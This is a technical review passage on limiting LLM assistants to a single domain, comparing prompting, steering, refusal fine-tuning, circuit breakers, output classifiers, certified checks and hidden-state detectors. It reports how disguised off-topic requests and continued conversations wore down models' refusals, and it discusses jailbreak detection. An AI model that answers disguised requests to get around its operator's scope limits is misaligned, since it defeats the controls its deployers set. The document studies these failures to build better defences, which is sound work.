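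Lei and colleagues steered both BankHelper and a medical scheduling assistant. Across the two assistants and three models, steering raised the score by 2.6 to 17.1 points, much less than the 41 points that P-ground gave Llama 3.3. These gains are still larger than the phrase "little benefit" in their introduction implies. On the scheduling assistant, steering raised Ministral's refusal of disguised questions from 0% to 39% but lowered its acceptance of permitted ones from 77% to 65%.

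Each vector came from only 15 permitted questions, run under the ordinary and inverted prompts. The search for the best setting covered the middle half of the model's layers and 13 strengths from −3 to 3. Phi-4 and Qwen3 did best with a positive strength, but Ministral did best with a negative one, which pushes the model the opposite way.

The design of the vector may explain this. The model accepts the 15 questions under the ordinary prompt and should reject them under the inverted one. The difference between the two sets of hidden states therefore reflects both following the bank's real rules and deciding to answer. Adding this difference might strengthen the rules in one model and only discourage refusal in another.

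Phi-4 is the only model that appears in both sets of results. Steering raised its score by 2.6 points on BankHelper and 3.8 on the scheduling assistant, while the two prompt additions raised it by about 17 and 18 points across all 21 assistants. The comparison is a little unfair to steering, because Phi-4 already scored 87 on BankHelper and had less room to improve there.

### Training the model to decline

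Yunis and colleagues compared prompting with several kinds of training. They drew queries from a public collection of tasks, grouped into categories such as summarisation, sentiment analysis and working out the result of a described program. In each experiment they chose some categories to accept and others to reject, usually with 2,048 training examples of each. They also tested every method on kinds of query missing from the training data, such as requests for recipes.

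The prompt told the model to answer only requests in the accepted categories and otherwise reply "I cannot answer that." All the other methods kept this prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give the correct answer to accepted requests and the fixed refusal to rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) paired the same two texts and trained the model to prefer the right one. A probe, a small classifier that read the hidden states, determined whether the model could answer.

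The table gives results for Mistral 7B. The first figure in each cell is for a model limited to six kinds of language task, and the second is for one limited to mathematics and programming. Answer quality ranges from 0 to 1.

| Method | Answer quality | Permitted queries refused | Familiar off-topic refused | Unfamiliar off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.25 / 0.15 | 10% / 16% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% |
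| Fine-tuning | 0.46 / 0.26 | 1% / 0% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% |
| DPO | 0.21 / 0.23 | 1% / 1% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 / 0.14 | 10% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 / 0.27 | 7% / 26% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 64% |
| Probe | – | 19% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the quality of permitted answers and almost eliminated needless refusals, so it meets the requirement that a scoped model still do its job well. It works less well on off-topic queries of kinds absent from training. The fine-tuned language-task model refused only 28% of these, fewer than with the prompt alone. Its off-topic training examples all came from mathematics and programming, and it seems to have learned to refuse those subjects rather than everything outside its domain. The mathematics model, which saw six kinds of off-topic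 query in training, refused 52% of unfamiliar ones.

In further experiments, models got better at refusing unfamiliar queries as the off-topic examples became more varied. Varying these examples is probably the easiest remedy for a bank, since general questions are simple to collect. Some methods worked with as few as 128 examples. Yunis and colleagues also limited a model to summarising news, so that it declined to summarise anything else, although fine-tuning again needed varied examples.

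Fine-tuning worked much worse for Lei and colleagues. They trained two models on 2,000 questions from ten assistants with different rules, hoping to teach them to tell permitted questions from forbidden ones in general. Qwen3 4B's refusal rate on plain off-topic questions fell from 60% to 3%, and its score fell from 51 to 9. Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 64 to 58. The models had generated the training answers to permitted questions without a system prompt, which may have taught them to answer regardless of what the prompt said. A bank has the easier problem of training a model for one fixed job, with that job's prompt in place.

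### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers fall between the two camps, because they aim at the hidden states but work through training. Yunis and colleagues took the method over from research on harmful requests. Let h be the hidden state that the original model computes at a chosen layer, and h_new the state after training. For permitted queries, training minimises

‖h − h_new‖²,

which keeps the states where they were. For off-topic queries it minimises

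max(0, cos(h, h_new)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two states. Suppose a request for a poem originally gave (3, 4). A new state of (6, 8) points the same way, so the cosine is 1 and the penalty is at its highest. A new state of (4, −3) is at right angles to the old one and has no penalty. Once training ends, no software intervenes while the model runs. The weights themselves now send off-topic queries to states from which the model cannot write a sensible answer.

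They may not lead to a sensible refusal either. In the extended version of the study, a model with circuit breakers responded to a request for a letter to a younger self by repeating "words" and "TV" over and over. Yunis and colleagues counted such repetition as a rejection, but a customer would see it as a fault. BankHelper would need another program to recognise the broken text and send the apology.

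Circuit breakers refused far more unfamiliar queries than fine-tuning did. They also changed the hidden states throughout the query, while fine-tuning and DPO mostly changed those near its end. Yunis and colleagues suggest that this is why circuit breakers held up better against adversarial prompts, although they judged none of their methods close to perfect against such prompts. Circuit breakers were also unstable to train, because small changes in the number of training steps changed the results a lot, and the best layers differed from model to model. Applying circuit breakers after fine-tuning preserved the better answers, but the mathematics model then refused 26% of permitted queries. Yunis and colleagues generally advise starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied off-topic examples are hard to get.

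### Prompting and steering on 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of prompting and steering, though it did not test refusal. It tested how well each method could make two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their replies to ordinary instructions. For each layer tested, it used 500 concepts from lists that describe SAE features. Another language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades.

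| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.89 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit to hidden states) | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.68 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.54 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.17 |

The prompt's lead grew with the size of the model. On the larger Gemma, the prompt scored about 1.07, twice as much as ReFT-r1. Differences of averages steered the model poorly, even though they were among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. The direction evidently carried information about the concept, but adding it to every hidden state was a poor way to use that information.

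The SAE score comes from adding a feature's direction to the hidden state. Wu and colleagues treated clamping as a side comparison, so the ranking is only indirect evidence about clamping. However, clamping moves the state along the same direction, and a badly chosen feature would hurt both methods. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to shallow feature labels.

Later work supports that explanation. Some features respond to a concept in the text a model reads but do little to make the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores features by their effect on the output and discards those with little effect. This nearly tripled the SAE scores on the larger Gemma, and at one of the two layers SAEs then beat every other steering method in the comparison. But the original scores were below 0.2, so the improved scores were still little more than half of the prompt's.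 *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a direct reply to the benchmark, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

Prompting remains the standard to beat. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) ran its own prompts, averaging 93 tokens, on the larger Gemma and obtained 1.079, almost exactly the original figure. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) even designs its steering to mimic what a prompt does.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to scoping. A model passes this test if it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply, but BankHelper has to behave differently depending on the question. Unlike a fixed vector, a prompt can express such a condition, and it takes only one sentence.

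### Checking the reply

An output classifier is a second model that classifies each finished reply as inside or outside the domain. If the reply is outside, the software sends the apology instead. The bank can retrain or replace the classifier without changing the main model, and can use the same classifier with models from several suppliers.

Disguising a request is also much less effective if a classifier checks the reply. A customer can disguise a request for a poem, but the answer is still four rhymed lines about the sea. Checking the reply helps less when it is short. Many of the disguised exam questions ask the assistant to output only the correct menu option, and a reply such as "B" could belong to any subject. The classifier then has to read the query too, so the disguise can mislead it again.

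Most classifiers offer only a measured success rate. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, wanted a mathematical limit that no prompt could break. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text from the domain. Write L(y|x) for the probability that the main model gives reply y to message x, and G(y) for the probability that the guide would write y without seeing any message. Let N be the number of tokens in y. The software then does the following:

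1. Let the main model write a reply y.
2. Send it if log₂[L(y|x)/G(y)] ≤ kN, where k is a threshold that the developer chooses.
3. Otherwise try again, up to T times in all, and then decline.

The limit follows in two lines. On each try, the chance that the main model writes y and the software accepts it is at most L(y|x). The software accepts y only if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y). Over T tries, the chance that the customer receives y is therefore at most

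T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The customer's message x no longer appears, so the limit holds for every possible prompt, including disguises nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose T = 1 and k = 6. If the guide gives each token of a 20-token verse a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, the limit is 2¹²⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴. If it gives each token of a 20-token banking answer a probability of 2⁻⁴, the limit is 2⁴⁰, which is above 1 and so doesn't restrict the answer.

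Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, using Llama 3 8B and a guide about one-fortieth its size. Without the check, the model answered 73.4% of a standard set of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ on the probability of every off-topic reply in their sample, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, because the check rejected some correct medical answers.

### What the certificate assumes

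The limit applies to one exact reply, but a poem about the sea can be written in countless ways. Adding up the limits for all off-topic replies of N tokens gives T × 2^(kN) times the guide's total chance of producing any of them. The sum is informative only if it is below 1, which in the example requires that chance to be below about 10⁻³⁶. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable. They instead use the highest limit found in a finite sample of forbidden replies, so the certificate doesn't directly cover replies outside the sample.

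In practice, VALID helps against a customer who tries to extract a particular text. An ordinary model will repeat almost any sentence when prompted, but VALID makes an exact off-topic sentence nearly impossible to obtain, provided that the guide assigns it a low probability.

The guide doesn't receive the customer's message, which protects it from manipulation but also leaves it without context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that replies "Once a year." That is a good answer to how often tax reports are due and a bad answer to how often to shower, but the guide cannot distinguish the two cases. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. The method also needs the probability of each token in the reply, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

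A small guide trained from scratch may be too weak for realistic conversation. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested VALID on logs of real chats, where it rejected more than half of permitted replies at every limit below 1. On the medical questions, with their own sample of forbidden replies, it kept only 31.8% of permitted replies at a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 0.4% at 10⁻¹⁰. The gap between these figures and the original results shows how much a certificate depends on the sample of forbidden replies.

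Zhang and colleagues replaced the guide with a small pretrained Llama model and trained it on off-topic replies as well as medical ones. One version raised the probability of medical text and lowered that of other text, and kept 65.5% and 45.1% at the same two limits. Another turned the guide into a classifier that gives the whole reply a single score, and kept 72.4% at both limits, compared with 72.5% without a check. The inequality still holds if a positive score replaces G(y), because its derivation doesn't require G to be a probability. But the scores need not add up to 1, so they put no useful limit on the total chance of an off-topic reply.

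The classifier version was very good as a plain detector. It scored 0.994 out of 1 for combined precision and recall on each of two collections of real chats, though its training included no off-topic replies from either. When it judged text that the main model had written, it caught 98.5% of off-topic replies and wrongly rejected 8.6% of medical ones. Its combined score fell to 0.80 on false medical explanations written in a convincing style, so a bank can't rely on a topic check to catch wrong statements about fees.

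### The reply from those who edit hidden states

Researchers who favour editing can fairly object that these comparisons used simple versions of their methods. Lei and colleagues built each vector from 15 questions and added it at a constant strength. Wu and colleagues added most of their directions to every hidden state, and activation capping and BarrierSteer were designed to avoid such unselective edits. Neither study tested conceptors, caps or barriers. The best trained edit, LoReFT, did much better, coming second in Wu and colleagues' ranking, ahead of ordinary fine-tuning. They group it with the fine-tuning methods, but it changes hidden states while the model runs. Trained edits do not always work well, though. ReFT-r1 closed less than half of the gap between differences of averages and prompting, and a plain steering vector trained on example replies scored 0.03, the lowest of all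 the methods.

They can also point out that models given these prompts still answer some disguised questions. With P-ground, GPT-5 answered 27% of them and Llama 3.3 answered 15%. A model that has answered one disguised question is also more likely to answer another. Lei and colleagues took disguised questions that a human-resources assistant had answered and continued the conversation with new ones. Llama 3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%, and Mistral Small's fell from 93% to 29%. Even Claude Opus 4.1, which had the highest score in the study, answered an off-topic coding question after a further transformation that Lei and colleagues chose not to publish.

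A limit on hidden states is reapplied at every token and doesn't depend on the model continuing to follow its instructions, but no published test shows that it would still work under the same treatment.

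## The case for reading hidden states without rewriting them

If software can tell from the hidden states that a customer has asked for a poem, it doesn't need to edit them. It can send BankHelper's fixed apology or pass the request to another assistant, and let the unmodified model answer every question it accepts. Answers about card fees then stay exactly as good as they were, which the definition of scoping requires and editing the hidden states can only approximate. The apology is also sure to be readable, because a person wrote it.

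Yunis and colleagues' probe refused over 90% of off-topic queries of kinds it wasn't trained on, which suggests that hidden states often contain the information needed to detect such queries. But the case for only reading them depends on the detector's error rate, because its mistakes do more harm than those of a small edit. A customer whose question it wrongly flags gets a refusal instead of an answer. When Chen and colleagues used their polytope to reject prompts instead of editing states, wrongful rejections cut Ministral's exam score by more than half.

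### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector gives each query a score, higher for queries that look off topic, and the software declines queries that score above a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen off-topic query scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three permitted queries score 1, 2 and 4 and three off-topic ones score 3, 5 and 6, the off-topic query scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

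A bank also has to choose a threshold. FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% detection, is the share of permitted queries that the software declines when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of off-topic ones. Even at an FPR95 of 11%, most of the declined queries can be permitted ones. If 500 of a bank's 10,000 daily queries were off topic, the software would decline 475 of those and 1,045 real banking questions.

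### Following features from layer to layer

Shaheen and Mendelson build their detector from permitted text alone. They process each text as follows:

1. Encode every token's hidden state at each layer with that layer's SAE.
2. Average each feature over the tokens, and drop features that are common in text of all kinds.
3. Keep the ten strongest features at each layer, recording which they are but not how strong.
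4. Pair each of the ten with each of the ten at the next layer, which gives 100 transitions per step.

From the permitted texts they count C(i, j), the number of times that feature j at one layer follows feature i at the layer before. The estimated probability of the transition is

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD),

where N(i) is the total count for feature i, D is the number of features in the dictionary, and α is a small constant that keeps unseen transitions from having a probability of zero. A new text's score is the average of −ln p over all its transitions.

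Suppose a feature for payments is active in 100 banking queries, so that N(i) = 1,000, and a feature for fees follows it 60 times. With α = 1 and D = 16,000, the transition from payments to fees has a probability of 61/17,000 and adds 5.6 to the sum before averaging. A transition from payments to rhyme, which never occurred in the banking queries, has a probability of 1/17,000 and adds 9.7.

The table compares this detector with a likelihood ratio. The ratio is a text's probability under a copy of the model fine-tuned on permitted text, divided by its probability under the original model. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

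| Permitted / off-topic text | Transitions, Gemma 2 2B | Transitions, Gemma 2 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts / sentences from film reviews | 0.98, 11% | 0.99, 7% | >0.99, 0.3% | >0.99, 0.4% |
| Newsgroup posts / whole film reviews | 0.92, 62% | 0.95, 34% | >0.99, 0.7% | >0.99, 2% |
| One news section / three others (average of four) | 0.92, 36% | 0.85, 47% | 0.77, 73% | 0.75, 75% |
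| Requests about music, books and films / weather and restaurants | 0.97, 15% | 0.90, 32% | 0.97, 15% | 0.98, 9% |
| CLINC150: 150 kinds of request / anything else | 0.74, 83% | 0.84, 48% | 0.87, 56% | 0.85, 64% |

The likelihood ratio was almost perfect when the off-topic text differed in both subject and style. Transitions did much better on news sections, where only the subject changes. That is closer to a bank's problem, but the average false-positive rate was still above a third.

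CLINC150 is a collection of short requests to an assistant, sorted into 150 narrow intents that range from banking queries to mechanical instructions. On the smaller Gemma, catching 95% of the off-topic requests would have meant declining 83% of the permitted ones. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the SAE's features, which are coarser than the intents. Many intents activate overlapping sets of features, so their transitions look alike, which Shaheen and Mendelson consider a fundamental limit of the approach. The breadth of the permitted set probably matters too. Because all 150 intents were permitted, the detector had to treat transitions from many unrelated tasks as normal, which left fewer that would look unusual. BankHelper's domain is narrower, but it requires equally fine distinctions. Describing the fee on a loan and advising someone to take the loan may well activate the same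 ten features.

Some of the errors on news come from debatable labels. When business news was the permitted subject, the technology articles that looked most like business included one about a quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway. Shaheen and Mendelson also list feature transitions to explain such cases, but they chose the least probable transitions in each article, which is an odd way to explain a low score. For a story about Microsoft's messaging software, the listed features include one labelled as electron interactions and superconductivity.

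The transitions carry information beyond the features themselves. In a simpler version of the detector, checking whether each feature had appeared in permitted text gave an average AUROC of 0.84. Checking pairs of features from neighbouring layers raised it to 0.92, and checking triples did not raise it further.

### Learning what typical text looks like

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) also trains a detector on acceptable text alone, in this case about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections. The detector, T3, reads the output of three separate sentence encoders (small models that turn a text into one vector) instead of the hidden states of the model that answers, so it could work with a model that a bank rents.

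For each encoder, T3 computes four numbers that describe where a new text lies relative to its neighbours. One indicates whether the text falls inside the neighbourhood of any harmless prompt, and another counts how many such neighbourhoods contain it. A statistical model learns the usual values of the 12 numbers across all encoders and flags texts whose values are unusual.

On six collections of toxic or hateful text, one version of T3 had an FPR95 between 2% and 19%. On collections of harmful requests, the same version's FPR95 ranged from 17% for AdvBench to 88% for BeaverTails and XSTest, so the abstract's claim of state-of-the-art performance across 18 benchmarks is overstated.

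The test design may explain part of this gap. The harmful examples came from each benchmark, while the harmless ones always came from the same three collections of instructions. A detector that could only tell tweets from instructions would do well on hate speech. XSTest consists of ordinary-looking questions, and T3's AUROC there was only 0.58. But T3 reached 0.98 on harmful requests that attackers had reworded as a student's questions.

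A bank would not mind if its detector rejected tweets, since they are off topic. Ganguly and colleagues also report that nearly every method they tried could almost perfectly separate mathematics problems, the permitted set, from philosophy, literature or cooking. No method did much better than chance at separating two sets of replies that both contained profanity and often differed by a single word. The subjects BankHelper needs to separate are somewhere between these extremes in difficulty.

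### Steering only when a condition holds

Conditional activation steering (CAST) combines reading with editing. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors, a condition vector c that describes a subject and a behaviour vector v that makes the model refuse. The edit is

h' = h + f(s) αv,

where s is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, and f(s) is 1 if s passes a threshold θ and 0 if it does not. When f(s) = 0, the state passes unchanged.

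Take c to be the banking direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from earlier. The state (3, 4, 1) has a dot product of 5 with c and a length of 5.1, so s = 0.98. The request for a poem, (1, 2, 3), has s = 2.2/3.74 = 0.59. A rule that adds v whenever s is below 0.8 would refuse the poem and leave the banking question alone. (The published version also squashes the projection before comparing it with h.)

A developer can block one subject by adding v when the inequality holds, or permit only that subject by reversing the inequality, as in the rule "if the query is not about legal advice, refuse". Developers can also join conditions with "or", so a bank could refuse any query that is not about banking or that asks for investment advice.

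To make v, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers. They averaged the hidden states over those openings and took the main direction of variation between the two groups. They made c the same way from prompts on and off the subject, then searched for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison (above or below) that best separated the two. The search can give unintuitive rules, such as the one for the model Hermes 2 Pro, which used layer 7 and treated a prompt as harmful if s was below 0.048.

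Three models with CAST refused 83% to 91% of 450 harmful requests and 2% to 6% of 500 harmless ones. Adding v to every state made models refuse harmless requests as well. The vectors that Lei and colleagues tried on BankHelper also changed every state. CAST's results answer the main objection to those vectors, but no one has published a test of CAST on their assistants.

For the one-domain rules, Lee and colleagues rewrote 1,200 everyday instructions to involve hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice or crime. They then limited a model to one category at a time. The model also refused queries from four categories that were not used to make the vectors, including gambling and financial advice. CAST worked better than a written instruction in most categories, though the models were from 2023 and 2024.

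The limit worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions. Across categories, it worked better the further the permitted category was from the others in meaning. It would therefore probably work less well for a bank, whose permitted subject is close in meaning to insurance, tax and investment.

Software that has already identified an off-topic query may not need to steer the model, since it can return a fixed apology instead. A steered refusal can mention what the customer asked for, which a fixed apology cannot, but steering can also fail and produce something other than a refusal, such as a poem.

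### A gate with a dial

CAST's switch is either on or off. *CLEAR* (2026) uses a gate that sets the strength of a safety adapter, a small set of added weights trained to refuse harmful requests. If W is one of the model's weight matrices and ΔW is the adapter's change to it, the layer computes

h' = (W + gΔW)h,

where g runs from 0 to 1. A small network computes g from the prompt's hidden states at three layers. It learned from labelled harmful and harmless prompts, with extra weight on the confusing ones, while the adapter learned only from harmful prompts paired with safe replies. Activation capping is also a conditional edit, but it checks each state and corrects only the shortfall, whereas this gate sets one strength for the whole reply.

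In the table, each cell gives the result for Llama 3 8B, then for Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | School mathematics solved | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning added | 32.3% / 9.5% | 2.8% / 4.8% | 75.1% / 46.5% | 66.8% / 56.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0% / 0.0% | 10.8% / 5.2% | 66.3% / 38.1% | 63.9% / 55.5% |
| Adapter always on | 0.0% / 1.0% | 6.4% / 4.4% | 66.7% / 38.2% | 64.2% / 54.5% |
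| Adapter with gate | 0.5% / 0.0% | 4.8% / 9.6% | 73.5% / 41.6% | 63.6% / 55.4% |

The gate preserved most of Llama's mathematics score but did not reduce its loss in general knowledge, and Gemma refused twice as many harmless prompts as before. A gate that can be partly open also loses one advantage of only reading hidden states, which is that accepted queries are left untouched. If a harmless question gets g = 0.2, the model answers it with a fifth of the adapter's change applied.

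The gate separated harmful from harmless prompts better in larger models, with AUROC rising from 0.78 for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to 0.96 for one with seven billion. In the smallest model, the average g for harmful prompts was only 0.09 higher than for harmless ones, yet harmful requests almost never succeeded. The adapter must have stopped them with little help from the gate.

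Luo, Wei and Zhao, in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, argue that similar gates are unreliable because they read the residual stream, where many kinds of information overlap. Their own method instead reads the output of each layer's feed-forward network before it joins the stream.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

Raising the threshold reduces wrong refusals and increases wrong acceptances. A bank can at least fix the rate of wrong refusals in advance, with a technique called conformal anomaly detection. It sets aside n permitted queries that played no part in building the detector. If m of them score at least as high as a new query, the new query's p-value is

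p = (m + 1) / (n + 1),

and the software declines the query if p is below a chosen level ε. With n = 999 and ε = 0.01, it declines only when at most eight of the 999 score as high. If new permitted queries come from the same source as the 999, the chance of wrongly declining one is below 1%, however poor the detector.

In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) applied this to two medical models. Their score was based on how many neurons they had to switch off before the model's answer changed, which meant generating the answer many times. The bound held for a model specialised in eye medicine but failed for a mental-health model at some of the higher values of ε. The technique works with any score, including the one from SAE transitions. However, it does not limit wrong acceptances, so a useless detector would meet the 1% bound while letting nearly every poem through.

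The bound also no longer applies when customers change what they ask. If the bank launches a mortgage, questions about it won't resemble the 999. The 1% is also an overall rate, and Shaheen and Mendelson warn that wrong refusals may be more common for some groups of users and some topics.

Detectors that read hidden states can become less accurate on long inputs. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) classifies a prompt by comparing its hidden states with those of a small bank of examples, and is designed for off-topic prompts as well as unsafe ones. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested the method on harmful content with 50 short examples of each class. The AUROC of the part that reads hidden states fell from 0.74 on short inputs to 0.55, barely better than guessing, on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens. The last token's hidden state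 shifts as a text grows, and a single vector for a long document dilutes the signal from one harmful passage. Adding a bank of longer examples and reading the state at every 256th token raised the AUROC to 0.83. A topic detector might have the same problem when a customer pastes in a whole account statement.

Detectors of this kind also depend on one model's hidden states, so a bank that replaced its model would have to rebuild the detector (*COGNIT-Guard*, 2026).

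### Drift after the query is accepted

A gate that reads only the question cannot detect when the reply leaves the domain. For example, a customer might ask why a card payment failed and get a correct explanation that wanders into advice on where to invest the money. CLEAR's gate would not detect this, because CLEAR computes g once from the prompt and uses the same value for every word of the reply.

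The obvious remedy is to read the reply's hidden states as the model writes, and the signal may be stronger there. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) found that during jailbreaks, the hidden states of generated tokens carried clearer signs of risk than the prompts did, and moved towards high-risk regions as the reply went on.

Mallagundla and Patel did this for topics. Their monitor, TopicScope, labels every token with one of seven business subjects, such as customer service, legal or healthcare. They trained it on 7,000 of 10,000 conversations written by GPT-5.6 Luna, most of which changed subject partway through. They ran the conversations through the one- and four-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and used SAEs to turn the hidden states at the last ten layers into features. They then trained a small network to label each token from 150 features per layer.

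On held-out conversations, the monitors reached a macro-F1 of 95% to 97% when the researchers used the topic labels to choose the features. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the seven subjects. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of tokens given a label that were labeled correctly, and recall, the share of tokens belonging to a subject that received its label. Raw hidden states worked about as well as SAE features, but on the larger Gemma they required a monitor with 7.6 to 20.7 million parameters, compared with 1.4 to 3.6 million for a fixed set of features.

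The monitors also worked on Gemma's own replies. With well-chosen features, they assigned 90% to 98% of the tokens to a subject that the prompt had asked about. Nobody had labelled those replies by hand, so this measures consistency with the prompt, not accuracy. It also doesn't show whether a monitor detects a change of subject at the right word.

TopicScope's main gap for scoping is that it has no label for "none of these". When Mallagundla and Patel inserted jokes and small talk, the monitors mostly classified them as general news. Low confidence sometimes revealed the insertions, with an AUROC of up to 0.92, but one type of network did barely better than chance when the researchers chose its features separately for each token. They suggest adding an off-topic class. They say gradual drift over many turns motivated the work, but they leave testing it for later.

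As with reconstruction errors, the software could not act on a single token. Gemma's replies averaged about 1,240 tokens, so if 3% of the labels were wrong, a typical reply would contain about 37 false alarms. The software would have to wait for a run of off-topic labels, and unless it held back the text in the meantime, the customer would read the start of the investment advice before it acted.

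## Whether a domain has a subspace of its own

The statement that banking has its own subspace can mean several things. The weakest is recognition, which means that software can detect from a hidden state's position in the subspace whether a text is about banking. Detectors need only this. Steering and clamping need control, which means that pushing the state along the subspace's directions changes what the model writes about. A retaining projection deletes everything outside the subspace and keeps everything inside it, so it needs containment, the much stronger claim that the subspace holds everything the model needs for banking questions and nothing that other subjects need.

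Suppose a hidden state had only three entries, one for how strongly a text concerns banking, one for grammar and one for rhyme. The banking entry alone would identify banking texts perfectly, and raising it might turn a conversation towards banking. But a model with only that entry couldn't write a sentence. If the developer kept the grammar entry too, the model could write sentences about banking or about other subjects.

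### Recognising a subject

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) examined the hidden states of 11 models on six scientific topics. Topic information consistently lay in low-dimensional subspaces, where flat boundaries could separate the topics. The separation was clearer in deeper layers and when the prompt called for structured reasoning.

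*Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* also finds that hidden states computed while a model reads a query reveal the query's domain, and uses them to choose which model should answer. In finance, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) trains linear classifiers on a model's hidden states. The best came within 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points of classifiers fine-tuned for the domain, and these linear classifiers always did better than asking the model itself.

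Separation is easy in a space with thousands of dimensions, though. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide any d + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points all lie in a flat space of fewer dimensions. With d = 4,096, it could separate 4,000 texts labelled at random. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six collections of labelled texts at 28 layers each and found that a flat boundary could perfectly separate the training examples in 152 of the 168 cases. Accuracy on new texts is better evidence than separation of the training examples that the model organises texts by subject.

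The fact that a few dimensions can separate several topics is also weak evidence that each topic has a small subspace of its own. The average hidden states for six topics always fit in a flat region of at most five dimensions, just as three points always fit in a plane. A few directions can therefore separate the topics even if the model uses thousands of directions to write about each one.

The signal may come largely from vocabulary. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post, tracks how well classifiers separate harmful from harmless prompts as the open model OLMo is trained. AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing. The post's likely explanation is that a few telltale words distinguish the two kinds of prompt. A banking detector that relied on words such as "card" and "activation" would accept the disguised request for a poem.

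### Changing the subject

Being able to recognize a domain in a model's hidden states makes it more likely that changing those states can control the model, but doesn't guarantee it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) finds that steering works better when the hidden states of the two sets of texts are well separated and the differences between individual pairs point in similar directions. In tests by Wu and colleagues, however, differences between average hidden states detected concepts well but steered the model poorly. *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* likewise distinguishes the concepts that researchers can read in a model's hidden states from the representations that control its engineering answers.

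The note *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) goes further and disputes that a direction has one meaning. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, including writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

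Activation capping assumes that a higher dot product with a banking direction means more banking, which Hewitt disputes. If one strength of the direction produces banking and another produces something else, raising a state's dot product to a threshold could have almost any effect.

Hewitt's vectors are even harder to handle with a retaining projection. A subspace contains every multiple of any vector in it and the sum of any two, so no subspace could keep the first of Hewitt's four tasks and exclude the other three. A bounded region could in principle, because it can include a vector at one strength and exclude it at another.

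One objection is that Hewitt had to search for these vectors, and ordinary text may never produce states like them. Hewitt replies that vectors from averages or SAEs are no more natural and usually steer less well, and asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it. That seems a fair demand of anyone offering a guarantee. For everyday use, a developer would mainly want to know whether a customer's message can produce such states. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave as the simple theory predicts.

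In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tests whether a steering vector for a concept encodes that concept. If it does, breaking the vector down into SAE features should turn up the matching feature. Shukla tried this on Gemma 2 2B with 950 concepts and four ways of making the vector, and the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Either the vectors change the model's behaviour in some other way, or the features are poorly labelled.

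Control doesn't require a learned direction. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. They chose neurons by looking at which passages activate each one most and what it contributes to the output, without training on labelled examples.

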